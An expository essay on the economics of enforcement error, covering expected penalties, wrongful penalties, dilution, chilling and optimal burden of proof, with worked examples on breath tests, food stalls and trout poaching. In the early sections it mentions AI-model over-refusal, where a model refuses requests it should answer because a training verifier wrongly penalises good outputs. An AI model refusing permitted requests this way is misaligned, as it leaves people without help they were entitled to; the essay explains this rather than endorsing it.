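# Over-deterrence when detection punishes the innocent

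## Penalties, detection and the two kinds of error

Over-deterrence is the loss that results when fear of a penalty keeps people from doing things worth more than any harm they cause. An enforcer who never makes mistakes can cause it by setting fines too high. The problem is harder when the enforcer also penalizes people who obeyed the rule. Some of them give up a lawful activity, others pay for unnecessary precautions, and a few decide that obeying is no longer worth the trouble. Economists have mostly studied over-deterrence through fines, courts and inspectors. It also occurs in the training of AI models, where a program or a second model (a verifier) marks each answer right or wrong and sometimes rejects a good one.

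### The expected penalty

The economic theory starts with a person deciding whether to break a rule, which would bring some gain and some chance of a penalty. Economists multiply that chance by the penalty's severity, meaning its size if imposed, and call the product the expected penalty. In an example from Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974), a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine makes an expected penalty of $100. A person who cares only about average outcomes, whom economists call risk neutral, breaks the rule whenever the gain is larger than the expected penalty.

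The basic rule, which Jeremy Bentham gave in the eighteenth century, is that a fine should equal the harm divided by the chance of catching the offender. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) applies this rule to an act that does $1,000 of harm and that the authorities detect a quarter of the time. The right fine is $4,000, because the expected penalty is then $1,000 and people commit the act only if they gain more from it than others lose. If the expected penalty exceeds the harm, some people give up acts that would have done more good than harm.

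Bentham took the chance of detection as given. Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an article that first appeared in 1968, treated it as something society chooses and pays for through police officers, judges and juries. Raising the penalty costs much less, at least when the penalty is a fine, since a fine only transfers money. Suppose the government raises the $4,000 fine to $10,000 and cuts policing until it catches only one offender in ten. The expected penalty is still $1,000 and a risk-neutral offender behaves exactly as before, but the government spends less on police. Becker extended this reasoning to the limit, where the chance of conviction is close to zero and the fine is high enough to compensate, though in practice a fine can't take more than the offender owns.

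Becker did not think this was enough to decide policy. Studies of seven American felonies suggested to him that offenders respond more to a change in the chance of conviction than to an equal percentage change in the punishment. He took this as a sign that they like risk, which would make them harder to deter with rare, severe penalties. He also noted that juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high. Stigler also worried about proportion, because a thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars may as well take five thousand.

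All of these reservations concern the guilty. As long as enforcement makes no mistakes, the innocent have no reason to care how severe the penalty is, and Polinsky and Shavell show why. Suppose the rule requires a $700 precaution that would prevent the $1,000 harm. People who face a one-in-four chance of a $4,000 fine will buy the precaution, and they will also buy it if the fine is $40,000. The larger fine does no harm to people who comply, because compliance is a complete defence. Polinsky and Shavell add in a parenthesis that people might spend too much on precautions if the legal process makes mistakes.

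### Two ways for a test to go wrong

*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) introduces the two kinds of error with a roadside alcohol test. Police stop and test drivers at random. If the device reads too low, a drunk driver goes free, which is a missed violation. If it reads too high, a sober driver pays the fine, which is a wrongful penalty.

Both terms apply only to drivers the police test. If a drunk driver never meets a checkpoint, he escapes detection without the device making an error. The difference matters because extra patrols catch more drunk drivers without making the device more accurate, and they also test more sober drivers.

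The police can trade one error for the other by moving the evidence threshold, which is how strong the evidence must be before they impose the penalty. If they fine only drivers whose readings are well above the limit, they punish fewer sober people but release more drunk ones. A better instrument can reduce both errors at once. *Detection of Alcohol-Impaired Drivers Using a Passive Alcohol Sensor* (Jones and Lund, 1986) describes checkpoints in Charlottesville, Virginia, where officers relied on their own observation and, on some weekends, also used a sensor that samples the air near the driver's mouth. With the sensor, officers detected 68 percent of the drivers with a blood alcohol level of 0.10 or more, up from 46 percent, and they detained drivers with low levels half as often.

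The same label can refer to opposite errors in different fields. Statisticians who take innocence as the default assumption call the punishment of an innocent person a Type I error. Polinsky and Shavell used the labels the other way round in 1998, then replaced them in 2005 with "mistaken conviction" and "mistaken acquittal". "False positive" is also ambiguous, because its meaning depends on what the detector is meant to detect. An alcohol sensor is meant to detect guilt, so its false positive is a sober driver, whereas a verifier in AI training usually checks for correct answers, so its false positive is a bad output that earned a reward.

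| Usage | Penalty for someone who complied | Violation that passes the check |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics, with innocence as the default | Type I error | Type II error |
| Polinsky and Shavell, 1998 | Type II error | Type I error |
| Polinsky and Shavell, 2005 | Mistaken conviction | Mistaken acquittal |
| Alcohol sensors | False positive | False negative |
| AI training with a verifier | Usually "false negative" | Usually "false positive" |
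| Plain terms | Wrongful penalty | Missed violation |

The plain terms in the last row mean the same thing in every field.

### When the innocent outnumber the guilty

When violations are rare, most of the people punished can be innocent even if the test classifies nearly everyone correctly. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect.

A survey by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration found in 2013 and 2014 that about 1.5 percent of drivers on weekend nights were at or above the legal alcohol limit. If police tested 10,000 such drivers with a device that caught 90 percent of those over the limit and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the rest (both error rates are invented), it would flag 135 of the 150 drivers over the limit and 197 of the 9,850 under it. If police fined everyone flagged, 59 percent of the 332 people fined would be innocent.

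Now suppose the police test only drivers they have seen swerving, and 15 percent of these are over the limit. For every 10,000 drivers tested, the same device correctly flags 1,350 drunk drivers and wrongly flags 170 sober ones. The innocent share of those fined falls to 11 percent because the police are testing a different group of drivers.

Real random testing programmes do better than the invented device. Australia's official Road Safety Data Hub reports 10,278,522 roadside breath tests in 2024, of which 0.6 percent were positive. That 0.6 percent includes any wrongful readings, so the tests cannot have flagged much more than 0.6 percent of sober drivers. The totals alone don't show how many of the roughly 62,000 positive results were wrong, but a wrongful rate of 0.3 percent would make it about half.

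The problem grows with the number of checks. A 2021 American law directs the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require technology in new cars that detects a drunk driver and then prevents or limits driving. *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, explains why no such rule exists yet. NHTSA knows of no technology that comes close to 99.9 percent accuracy, and it warns that even a system that accurate could make millions to tens of millions of errors a year, counting both kinds. The report doesn't show how the agency calculated that range, which looks low. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, so one check per trip and one error per thousand checks would produce about 227 million errors. Nearly all would fall on sober drivers, because the report estimates only 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving (for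 2020). The cars would therefore stop almost two sober drivers for every drunk one.

The share of punished people who are innocent is different from an innocent person's risk of being punished. In the checkpoint example, the share is 59 percent when the police test drivers at random and 11 percent when they test swerving drivers, but each sober driver they test runs the same 2 percent risk in both cases. People base their decisions on their own risk. The share and the number of innocent people punished matter for the total damage. Polinsky and Shavell point out that people who comply often far outnumber people who violate, so a small risk to each compliant person can add up to a large burden.

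### What people do when compliance is not safe

A driver is certain to meet a checkpoint that uses the invented device described earlier, and the fine is $1,000. The expected fine is $900 for driving drunk and $20 for driving sober, so staying sober saves the driver $880. With a worse device that still catches 90 percent of drunk drivers but wrongly flags 30 percent of sober ones, the expected fine for driving drunk is still $900, but the expected fine for driving sober rises to $300. Staying sober now saves only $600. A driver who values the drinks at $700 would therefore stay sober under the first device but drive drunk under the second.

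This loss of deterrence is dilution. Errors shrink the gap between the expected penalties for violating and for complying, which gives people a reason to comply. Missed violations lower the expected penalty for violating, and wrongful penalties raise the expected penalty for complying. Stigler had already observed that convicting the innocent encourages crime for this reason. Polinsky and Shavell credit the economist Ivan Png, who modelled both errors in 1986, as the first to emphasise the point. "Over-deterrence" is an awkward name for this part of the problem, since the result is more violation.

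Other people respond by giving up the activity. A teetotaller whose evening drive is worth $200 goes out when the expected wrongful fine is $20 but stays at home when it is $300. The trip would have harmed nobody, so its whole value is lost. Giving up harmless and valuable activity for fear of a wrongful penalty is called chilling. It depends on an exit option, which is a choice that avoids the risk of penalty, such as staying at home, closing a business or turning away a difficult patient. A language model's exit option is to refuse the request, and AI researchers call it over-refusal when a model refuses requests it should have answered.

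People who can't leave and won't violate may take excessive care instead. A driver who would be legally sober by eight in the morning waits until noon, in case the device reads high. This waste is easy to overlook because it looks like conscientiousness. Polinsky and Shavell explain that when an inspector measures precautions with some error, people can reduce the chance of being wrongly measured below the standard by exceeding it, and under fairly general conditions they do go beyond the optimal level. They trace the idea to Richard Craswell and John Calfee, also in 1986.

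### Milder penalties, harsher penalties or better evidence

Wrongful penalties give an enforcer reasons both to lower the fine and to raise it. Lowering it would reduce the harm to people who did nothing wrong, while raising it would offset dilution. With the bad device, a fine of about $1,467 would restore the original $880 gap between the expected fines for driving drunk and driving sober. But it would also make chilling worse, because the expected fine on sober drivers would rise from $300 to $440, and teetotallers whose trips are worth between those amounts would also stay home.

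Errors by themselves do not overturn Becker's argument for rare, severe penalties either. If the authorities wrongly penalise 2 percent of the compliant people they examine, a compliant person faces an expected wrongful penalty of $20 whether they examine one person in four and fine $4,000 or examine one in ten and fine $10,000. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that when people are risk neutral, the highest possible fine remains the best one despite these mistakes, provided that the authorities can reduce detection to match. But most people are not indifferent between a small chance of losing $4,000 and a smaller chance of losing $10,000. Polinsky and Shavell find that when people dislike risk, protecting the compliant majority can justify a much lower fine.

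The remaining option is to leave the penalty unchanged and alter the standard or quality of evidence. A stricter threshold spares some of the innocent but also releases some of the guilty, and later work by the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow centres on how strict it should be. Better instruments, like the sensors in Charlottesville, avoid this trade-off, but they cost money, and the attraction of severe penalties was that they saved money on enforcement.

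## How wrongful penalties weaken deterrence and drive out lawful activity

When a breath-test device sometimes reads high, sober drivers can be fined too, so staying sober saves a driver less than the whole fine. Polinsky and Shavell express this reduction in a formula. A risk-neutral person would gain g by breaking a rule, and the fine is f. The authorities examine him with probability p, whether or not he broke the rule. If he broke it, they miss the violation with probability εA (A for acquittal). If he complied, they fine him anyway with probability εC (C for conviction).

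Breaking the rule gives him g, less an expected fine of p(1 − εA)f. Complying gives him nothing, less an expected fine of pεCf. He therefore breaks the rule if

g − p(1 − εA)f > −pεCf,

which rearranges to

g > (1 − εA − εC)pf.

The part in brackets is the detector's discriminating power, J. With a perfect detector, J is 1 and the person compares his gain with the ordinary expected penalty, pf. A detector that misses 20 percent of violations and wrongly penalises 10 percent of compliant people has a J of 0.7. If the authorities use it on everyone, a $1,000 fine deters only as well as a $700 fine would with a perfect detector.

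Missed violations and wrongful penalties weaken deterrence equally. Suppose everyone is checked and the fine is $1,000. A rise of one percentage point in the rate of missed violations lowers the expected fine for violating by $10, while the same rise in the rate of wrongful penalties raises the expected fine for complying by $10. Either change shrinks the difference between the two expected fines by $10, which gives people less reason to comply.

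This equality holds for error rates but not for numbers of people, since those who comply usually outnumber those who don't. It also leaves out people who are deciding whether to take part in an activity at all. Polinsky and Shavell note that, other things equal, missed violations draw people into an activity and wrongful penalties drive them out.

The formula also requires J to be positive, meaning that a guilty person is more likely to pay the fine than an innocent one. If J is zero, both are equally likely to pay, so raising the fine deters nobody.

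If the authorities can't change how often they examine people, they must raise the fine to offset dilution. For Jpf to equal the harm, h, the fine must be h/(Jp), which is Bentham's rule, h/p, divided by J. It is less clear how errors should affect spending on detection. Reaching a given level of deterrence takes more examinations than it would without errors, but each examination deters less, and Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the best rate of detection could move either way.

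The argument so far treats compliance as a choice between two options. Schwartz (1998), in the encyclopedia entry *Legal Error*, traces the result to that assumption. Someone who can comply more or less thoroughly may respond to errors by taking extra care. Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, gives the example of a robber who owns a toy gun. If a court might mistake it for a real one, he has less reason to choose the toy over a real gun, as the formula predicts, but he might also decide to carry neither.

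### The higher fine and the people who did nothing wrong

Ivan Png's *Optimal Subsidies and Damages in the Presence of Judicial Error* (1986) examines how court errors affect people engaged in a lawful activity. Under the accident law he considers, a person who injures someone pays damages if a court finds that he was careless. Png's example, as Lando describes it, is riding a motorcycle with or without care. When courts misjudge care, riders tend to take too little of it, and the risk of wrongly having to pay damages acts as a tax on riding itself. Chakraborty and McAfee, in *Let the Punishment Fit the Crime*, summarise the remedy as a subsidy for the rider and a penalty on top of ordinary liability.

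In a hypothetical street market, each food stall either carts away its used frying oil or pours it down the drain, which does $100 of damage. An inspector checks every stall every day. She misses 20 percent of the stalls that pour oil down the drain and wrongly fines 10 percent of those that don't.

If the inspector never made mistakes, a $100 fine would be right, because a polluting stall does $100 of damage. But she fines 80% of polluting stalls and 10% of honest ones, so a $100 fine costs a polluting stall $80 on average and an honest one $10. Polluting therefore adds only $70 to a stall's expected fine, and any stall that saves more than that by polluting will pollute. Raising the fine to about $143 ($100 divided by 0.7) brings the difference back to $100, so stalls pollute only when they save more than the damage they do.

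The correction raises the expected fine for honest stalls from $10 a day to about $14, so a harmless stall that would make $12 a day before fines closes instead of staying open. The authorities can reverse this by paying a subsidy of $14 a day to every stall that opens.

| Scheme | Average cost of opening honestly | Average cost of opening and pouring | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 fine | $10 | $80 | $70 |
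| $143 fine | $14 | $114 | $100 |
| $143 fine and $14 subsidy | $0 | $100 | $100 |

With the subsidy, each stall pays on average exactly the cost of the damage it does, which is nothing for honest stalls and $100 for polluters. Polluters have to receive the subsidy too, since the inspector can't reliably identify them. The subsidy doesn't weaken deterrence, because a stall receives the same $14 however it disposes of its oil.

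Honest stalls' own fines also cover their subsidy, since they pay an average of $14 a day in wrongful fines and get $14 a day back. The arrangement resembles compulsory insurance against the inspector's mistakes. The subsidy stays the same however often she visits, because the corrected fine rises as her visits become less frequent.

However, the mix of errors matters a good deal, because both kinds weaken deterrence equally but only wrongful penalties take money from honest stalls. If she missed 10 percent of polluters and fined 20 percent of honest stalls, J would still be 0.7 and the corrected fine would still be $143, but honest stalls would pay $29 on average and the subsidy would have to double. With error rates of 40 percent each way, the fine would be $500 and the subsidy $200, and whether a stall was fined would depend mostly on chance.

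A stallholder could also exploit the scheme by setting up for five minutes, selling nothing, collecting the $14 and leaving before the inspector arrived. If the authorities can't or won't pay a subsidy, the best fine is a compromise between deterring polluters and not driving out honest stalls.

### Whether a corrected penalty exists

Png's model has one type of injurer, but real penalties apply to people with different reasons for what they do. Chakraborty and McAfee ask whether a single schedule of penalties can guide all of them when the evidence is unreliable. Their main example is speeding, where each speed imposes some cost on other road users. If the police measured speed perfectly, a fine equal to that cost would make every driver take it into account, whether he was late for work or just enjoyed driving fast. With an imperfect device, the police need fines that average out to that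 cost at each true speed.

Authorities have to manage this with a single schedule of penalties. In some economic models, an authority offers people a menu of contracts and learns about them from their choices, but drivers don't sign contracts with the police before they speed. The closest example Chakraborty and McAfee mention is a 1990 proposal in the Texas legislature, which never reached a vote, to sell coupons in advance that would have excused modest speeding tickets.

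A correct penalty schedule provably exists for risk-neutral people if the evidence can separate the behaviours that the desired penalties separate. Suppose a roadside camera can only flash or not flash, and it flashes at 10 percent of cars doing 60 miles an hour, 50 percent of cars doing 80 and 90 percent of cars doing 100. One driver always does 80. Another does 60 on half of her trips and 100 on the other half. The camera flashes at both of them half the time, so any fine that depends only on flashes costs them the same on average.

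That is no problem if the three speeds impose costs of $0, $50 and $100, because both drivers then impose an average cost of $50 per trip. The police could charge $112.50 for a flash and pay drivers $12.50 when there is none, and the average charge would equal the cost at each speed. But if the costs are $0, $20 and $100, the steady driver should pay $20 per trip and the other driver $50. No schedule based on flashes can charge them differently, so the police would need a camera that recorded more.

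Chakraborty and McAfee show that this is the only kind of obstacle. When behaviour varies continuously, the authorities may be unable to match the right schedule exactly, but they can come as close to it as they like.

The street market is the simplest case, with two behaviours and two verdicts, and the condition is that J is not zero. The schedule charges a stall about $129 when the inspector finds it guilty and pays it $14 when she clears it, which is equivalent to the $143 fine and the $14 subsidy. In principle, a negative J would also work, because an inspector who is wrong more often than chance still provides information, and the authorities could fine the stalls she cleared.

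In the market, correcting for error raises the fine, but this is not a general rule. For small errors that average out to zero, Chakraborty and McAfee derive an approximate correction:

fine at reading x ≈ s(x) − ½σ²s″(x).

Here s(x) is the harm done at level x, σ² is the variance of the measurement error, and s″(x) measures how quickly the harm curve steepens. If the curve steepens as x rises, s″(x) is positive and the corrected fine is lower than the harm.

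Suppose a factory that emits x tonnes of a pollutant does x² dollars of harm, so ten tonnes do $100 of harm. The meter is right on average, but its readings have a standard deviation of 3 tonnes (a variance of 9). If the authorities fine the factory the square of the reading, it pays $109 on average for ten tonnes, because high readings add more to the fine than low readings take off. The formula reduces every fine by $9, which in this case makes the average fine exactly equal to the harm.

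The overcharge is $9 however much the factory emits, so it gives the owner no reason to emit more or less. It only shuts down factories whose business is worth less than $9 a period after they pay for the harm they do. The error chills activity without diluting deterrence, so the right response is a milder penalty. With the inspector's all-or-nothing verdicts, error narrowed the gap between the expected fines for complying and violating, and restoring that gap took a harsher fine.

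Chakraborty and McAfee acknowledge limits to their result. It no longer guarantees the best outcome when people dislike risk. It assumes that people accept their penalties, although a large penalty gives them a reason to go to court. Courts may also object to a penalty schedule that is right on average but occasionally imposes a penalty far out of proportion to what someone did.

### Punishment for someone else's crime

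The errors discussed so far are mistakes about what a person did. Courts also make mistakes of identity, in which they punish one person for another's act. Lando argues that these mistakes do not dilute deterrence in the way the formula describes. The journal version of this argument, Lando (2006), started a dispute that lasted more than a decade.

A speed camera can lead to both kinds of mistake. It may measure a car's speed wrongly, or the police may misread the number plate in its photograph. A wrong speed reading can cause a wrongful fine only for someone driving legally, because a speeding driver's fine would be correct. A misread plate can give a driver another car's ticket whether or not he speeds himself, so if that risk costs him $5 a year on average, he bears that cost either way.

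Let r be the expected cost of being mistaken for someone else. The expected penalty is p(1 − εA)f + r for speeding and r for driving legally. The difference, p(1 − εA)f, does not depend on r.

The same reasoning covers serious crimes. If a man decides not to rob a bank, there is no robbery to convict him of. A court might still convict him of someone else's robbery, but it might do that even if he had robbed a bank himself. Lando applies this argument to any crime that leaves tangible harm, such as murder or assault.

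Suppose a rule of evidence that favours defendants increases missed violations by as much as it reduces wrongful penalties. On the traditional view, the rule leaves deterrence unchanged because both errors weaken it equally. If Lando is right, the same rule lowers deterrence for murder and robbery. People who want strong protection for the innocent would then have to defend it on other grounds, such as fairness or the suffering of the wrongly convicted.

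Lando accepts that identity errors can weaken deterrence, because the police may stop looking for the real offender once a court convicts someone else. To set a rough upper limit on this effect, he assumes one wrongful conviction for every ten offences, which he considers very high for most serious crimes, and a 30 percent chance that the police would otherwise have caught the real offender. Eliminating every wrongful conviction would then raise an offender's chance of punishment by three percentage points. That increase would matter little if offenders already faced a 60 percent chance of conviction, but if they faced a 15 percent chance, it would raise that chance by a fifth.

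A criminal whom the police already know might also reason that if he doesn't mug a passer-by, someone else will and he will get the blame. Lando estimates this risk at half a percent in an example with ten other suspects and expects it to be lower in most situations. Other effects strengthen deterrence. Courts punish repeat offenders more severely and may suspect someone with a record more readily, so a first conviction increases the chance of a later wrongful conviction and the punishment for it.

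### The offender who goes free

Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, object that every mistake of identity lets a guilty person escape. In their example, the fine is $50 and an offender has a 50 percent chance of conviction, so the expected fine is $25. If courts make mistakes about the act and wrongly convict 10 percent of innocent people, an innocent person's expected fine is $5, and the gap between the expected fines for offending and staying honest falls to $20. If courts make mistakes of identity instead, everyone faces the extra $5, whether or not they offend, so by Lando's reasoning the gap stays at $25. But Garoupa and Rizzolli suppose that these mistakes also reduce the chance of convicting a guilty person to 40 percent, which lowers the gap to $20 again.

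In their model, the number of missed offenders equals the number of people convicted of someone else's crime, so more mistakes of identity mean more missed offenders and therefore more crime. The cancellation holds only if mistakes about the act fall at the same time and at one particular rate, which they see no reason to expect.

The weak part of the model is its assumption that each missed offender corresponds to one wrongful conviction. Many crimes remain unsolved, and the offender escapes without anyone being punished in his place. The numerical example itself begins with half of the offenders going free and no wrongful convictions. Garoupa and Rizzolli say in a footnote that the model could easily allow several missed offenders for each wrongful conviction. Changing the ratio would still leave a fixed link between the two errors, and that link produces the result.

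A hypothetical town illustrates the disagreement. It has 100,000 residents and 100 robberies a year, each by a different robber, and its courts convict the wrong person in 20 of them. An ordinary resident's annual risk of wrongful conviction is one in 5,000. The effect on robbers depends on what would have happened in those 20 cases without the wrongful convictions. If the police would have left them unsolved, deterrence is unchanged, as Lando argues. If the police would have caught the real robber every time, a robber's chance of punishment is 20 percentage points lower than it could have been, which is the loss that worries Garoupa and Rizzolli. Applying the 30 percent figure from Lando's estimate to those 20 cases gives a loss of six points.

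Garoupa and Rizzolli are right that some wrongful convictions coincide with weaker deterrence, but the lost deterrence comes entirely from the robbers who got away. The formula already counts those robbers as missed violations, so subtracting the wrongful convictions as well would count the same loss twice.

In *How does the probability of wrongful conviction affect the standard of proof?*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2017) model a looser link between missed offences and wrongful convictions. Only some missed offences lead to the conviction of an innocent person, and that share falls as courts demand stronger evidence. In this model too, a person's decision whether to offend depends on his chance of being punished for his own crime. The risk of being punished for someone else's crime cancels out because it is the same whether or not he offends.

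Mistakes of identity also do a harm that the earlier papers had not stressed. Each new crime gives the courts another chance to convict the wrong person. If that happens after one robbery in 20, the average harm done by a robbery includes a twentieth of a wrongful prison sentence, which the robber has no reason to consider. More people therefore commit crimes than is socially optimal, and deterrence is more valuable even where mistakes of identity don't weaken it. The later published version, *Identity errors and the standard of proof*, finds that the shortfall in deterrence grows as more of the missed offences lead to the punishment of an innocent person.

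### People who never come before a court

Lando and Mungan (2018), in *The effect of type-1 error on deterrence*, defend the cancellation and question the traditional view of mistakes about the act. A court can only misjudge people who come before it, and for many offences lawful people seldom do. The Polinsky and Shavell formula uses the same chance of examination, p, for everyone, which suits random breath tests but not a rule that the authorities enforce only after some harm has occurred.

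The formula is easy to adjust. If the authorities examine violators with probability pV and compliant people with probability pC, a person violates when

g > [pV(1 − εA) − pCεC]f.

When inspections follow a sign of violation, wrongful penalties matter only to the extent that compliant people are inspected. Suppose the market inspector comes only when a drain is blocked. Polluting stalls always block their drains, and one in five honest stalls also has a blocked drain. With the same error rates as before, the corrected fine is about $128 instead of $143, and an honest stall's expected fine is less than $3 instead of $14. If honest stalls never had blocked drains, they would never be inspected, so the inspector's tendency to blame the innocent would not affect anyone's choice. The fine would then be $125, to make up for missed violations.

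The last case is the extreme one in the working paper *The Effect of Type-1 Error on Deterrence* (2015). If acting lawfully rules out the harm, and proceedings start only when the harm occurs, a court never has the chance to punish lawful conduct by mistake. This is also why the bank robbery example is so persuasive.

For mistakes about the act, whether wrongful penalties weaken deterrence depends largely on how cases begin. The traditional formula is right for checks that apply to everyone equally, such as grading every output of an AI model in training. Lando and Mungan are right about offences that come to light through harm that lawful people rarely cause. Insider trading, which Garoupa and Rizzolli mention, falls in between because a shrewd investment may look like an illegal one. Successful lawful traders attract investigation for the same reason as guilty ones, so wrongful penalties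 can weaken deterrence even if the authorities don't check anyone at random.

Lando and Mungan also argue that chilling is not a general phenomenon, and so can't explain why criminal courts demand strong evidence for every kind of crime. This is plausible for a crime like burglary, which has no obvious related lawful activity that people could give up out of fear. But the cancellation argument doesn't establish the general claim. The risk of a misread number plate is the same for drivers who speed and drivers who don't, so it doesn't affect the decision to speed, but it does affect the decision to own a car. Someone who sells his car escapes the risk, and if misread plates cost each owner $5 a year, people whose cars are worth less than that to them will sell. Mistakes of identity can therefore chill a lawful activity without diluting deterrence, if the activity is what exposes people to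 suspicion.

Withdrawal from a lawful activity is not always a loss. Lando and Mungan point out that wrongful penalties can lower activity to a better level. Png's motorcyclists are an example, since even a careful rider has accidents. If he causes $10,000 of harm once in 100 years, his riding imposes $100 of expected harm a year on other people, but he pays none of it under a rule that holds only careless riders liable. Polinsky and Shavell explain that people therefore do too much of an activity under such a rule, unless the risk of wrongful liability is high enough to reverse the effect. If courts wrongly blame careful riders for one in ten of their accidents and award the $10,000, a careful rider pays about $10 a year on average. This is a tax on lawful riding, but it is only a tenth of the harm that lawful riding does. Refunding it would put more motorcycles on the road when there are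 already too many, whereas the honest stalls deserved their $14 because they did no damage.

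## How large the penalty should be when some of the punished are innocent

Png's remedy for wrongful penalties was to raise the fine and subsidize everyone in the trade. Few authorities compensate people for the risk of a wrongful fine, and those that don't have to decide how much legitimate activity to lose for the sake of deterrence. Louis Kaplow built his theory of the burden of proof around this trade-off. His examples include shops whose promotional prices look like an attempt to ruin a competitor, companies that face lawsuits after an honest share offering, and doctors who turn away high-risk patients.

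### The best fine when nothing else can change

Kaplow (2012), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, divides people into two groups. Some can do something harmful, and others can do something harmless that an official might mistake for it. Each person knows which kind of act he can do and what it is worth to him, but the authorities know neither. Everyone can also do nothing, which carries no risk of punishment.

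Suppose a lake holds a protected trout and a common trout that looks much like it, and on any given day an angler can reach only one of them. Over a season, anglers have 1,000 chances to fish for the protected trout and 100,000 chances to fish for the common one. Each trip for the protected trout does $100 of harm, and trips for the common trout do none. For both kinds of trip, the value to the angler is spread evenly between $0 and $200. Wardens check one boat in ten, and they fine 80 percent of the poachers and 10 percent of the lawful anglers they check.

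In Kaplow's notation, π is the share of acts that the authorities examine (0.1 on the lake), and pH and pB are the chances that an examination ends in a penalty for a harmful act and for a benign one (0.8 and 0.1). The relative mass of harmless acts, γ, is the number of harmless opportunities for each harmful one, here 100. The harm is h and the fine is s. A risk-neutral poacher goes out if the trip is worth more to him than πpHs, his expected fine, and a lawful angler goes out if it is worth more than πpBs. Social welfare is then

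W = ∫ (b − h) fH(b) db + γ ∫ b fB(b) db − e,

where b is the value of a trip, fH and fB describe how common each value is, and e is the cost of enforcement. The first integral covers poaching trips worth more than πpHs and counts each one's value minus the harm. The second covers lawful trips worth more than πpBs and counts their whole value.

Kaplow takes the fine as given for most of his analysis, but the model yields a simple formula for the best fine when the patrols and the evidence threshold are fixed and trips of both kinds vary evenly in value over the same range. Raising the fine by a dollar raises a poacher's expected fine by πpH. The poachers who then stay at home were barely willing to go, so each one saves society h − πpHs. The same dollar raises a lawful angler's expected fine by πpB, and each lawful trip it stops was worth πpBs. The best fine makes the total gain equal the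 total loss:

pH(h − πpHs) = γpB(πpBs),

which gives

s* = pH·h / [π(pH² + γpB²)].

If the wardens never fined lawful anglers, the best fine would be $1,250, which makes a poacher's expected fine equal to the harm. With a wrongful-penalty rate of 10 percent, the best fine falls to $952 if there are 20 lawful trips for each poaching trip, and to $488 if there are 100.

At a fine of $1,250, a lawful angler expects to lose $12.50 a trip, so lawful anglers give up 6,250 trips worth about $39,000. At $488, they give up only about 2,440 trips, worth $5,900. But poachers now expect to pay $39 a trip instead of $100, so they take about 305 more trips, which do $9,300 more harm than they are worth. Lowering the fine therefore reduces the total loss from about $39,000 to about $15,200.

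The wrongful-penalty rate is squared in the formula because a higher rate stops more lawful trips and the additional ones are worth more. If the wardens wrongly fined 20 percent of the lawful anglers they checked, the best fine would drop to $172. For the same reason, concentrating wrongful penalties on a few people is usually worse than spreading them out. Suppose the wardens encountered only half of the lawful trips but checked those twice as often. The number of wrongful fines would stay the same if nobody changed plans, but the value of the trips that anglers abandoned would double.

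The earlier formula, h/(Jp), under which errors raise the best fine, gives $1,429 with the lake's error rates (J = 0.7). It differs from these results because it makes a different assumption about what a potential violator does if he obeys. In the earlier formula, he might still be fined, so wrongful penalties weaken his reason to comply. On the lake, he stays at home, where no warden can fine him, so wrongful penalties cause chilling but no dilution. The same error rates can therefore justify a fine above or below $1,250, depending on whether people who give up a violation still risk wrongful penalties. Many real cases are a mixture, since some would-be poachers would fish lawfully instead.

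Even on the lake, the formula determines only the product of the fine and the share of boats checked. The wardens could keep the $1,250 fine and check about one boat in 26. Everyone's expected fine would be the same as with a $488 fine and one check in ten, and the patrols would cost less, so Becker's argument for severe, rare penalties still applies. Chilling is a reason to lower the expected fine, but the authorities have to lower the fine itself only if they can't cut back on checks.

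### Raising the fine and the evidence threshold together

The advice changes when the authorities can also choose how much evidence to require. In Kaplow's model, an examination produces a single number that tends to be higher for harmful acts, and the authorities impose the penalty if the number is above a threshold. Suppose the wardens score each fish for its resemblance to the protected trout, and each species' scores follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. For the wardens to fine 80 percent of poachers and 10 percent of lawful anglers, the two species' average scores must be about 2.1 standard deviations apart.

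Now suppose the authorities double the fine from $1,250 to $2,500 and raise the threshold until the wardens fine only 40 percent of the poachers they check. A poacher's expected fine is still $100. But the stricter threshold cuts the share of checked lawful anglers who are fined from 10 percent to about 0.9 percent, so a lawful angler's expected fine falls by about 83 percent, from $12.50 to $2.18.

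This works because a stricter threshold drops the weakest cases first. Among the people the wardens used to fine, half of the poachers and 91 percent of the lawful anglers have scores between the old threshold and the new one. Doubling the fine doubles the expected fine for both groups. Extra patrols would also raise both expected fines in the same proportion, but patrols cost money.

The table compares several policies for the lake. The loss is the value of lawful trips that anglers give up plus the net harm of poaching trips worth less than $100 to the poacher.

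| Fine | Poachers fined when checked | Lawful anglers fined when checked | Expected fine for poaching | Expected fine for a lawful trip | Loss per season |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,250 | 80% | 10% | $100 | $12.50 | $39,100 |
| $488 | 80% | 10% | $39 | $4.88 | $15,200 |
| $1,250 | 54% | 2.1% | $67 | $2.62 | $4,450 |
| $2,500 | 40% | 0.9% | $100 | $2.18 | $1,200 |
| $5,000 | 20% | 0.15% | $100 | $0.76 | $140 |

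If the authorities keep the original evidence threshold and patrols, their best option is to reduce the fine from $1,250 to $488. Keeping the fine at $1,250 and requiring stronger evidence works more than three times as well, and raising both the fine and the evidence threshold works better still.

Kaplow proves the general result by comparing how fast the two conviction rates change. Let P′B be the increase in pB per unit increase in pH when the authorities relax the threshold. If P′B is greater than pB/pH, relaxing the threshold raises the risk of conviction by a larger percentage for innocent people than for guilty ones, and tightening it lowers that risk by a larger percentage for the innocent. The inequality must hold when enforcement effort and the threshold are both optimal, because otherwise the authorities could relax the threshold, cut patrols and save money without chilling any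 more innocent activity. It also holds at every threshold if stronger evidence always points more strongly to guilt, as it does with the bell curves.

The argument applies to minor offences too. Earlier models gave a reason to punish them lightly. The same patrol may catch both litterers and muggers, so if there are enough officers on the street to deter mugging, a small fine is enough to deter littering. Kaplow answers that the authorities could raise the fine for littering too and demand better proof, so that fewer innocent people would have to worry. He admits that this makes the moderate penalties found in practice harder to explain. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, does not recommend the highest possible penalties and says only that errors provide no simple, strong reason for low ones.

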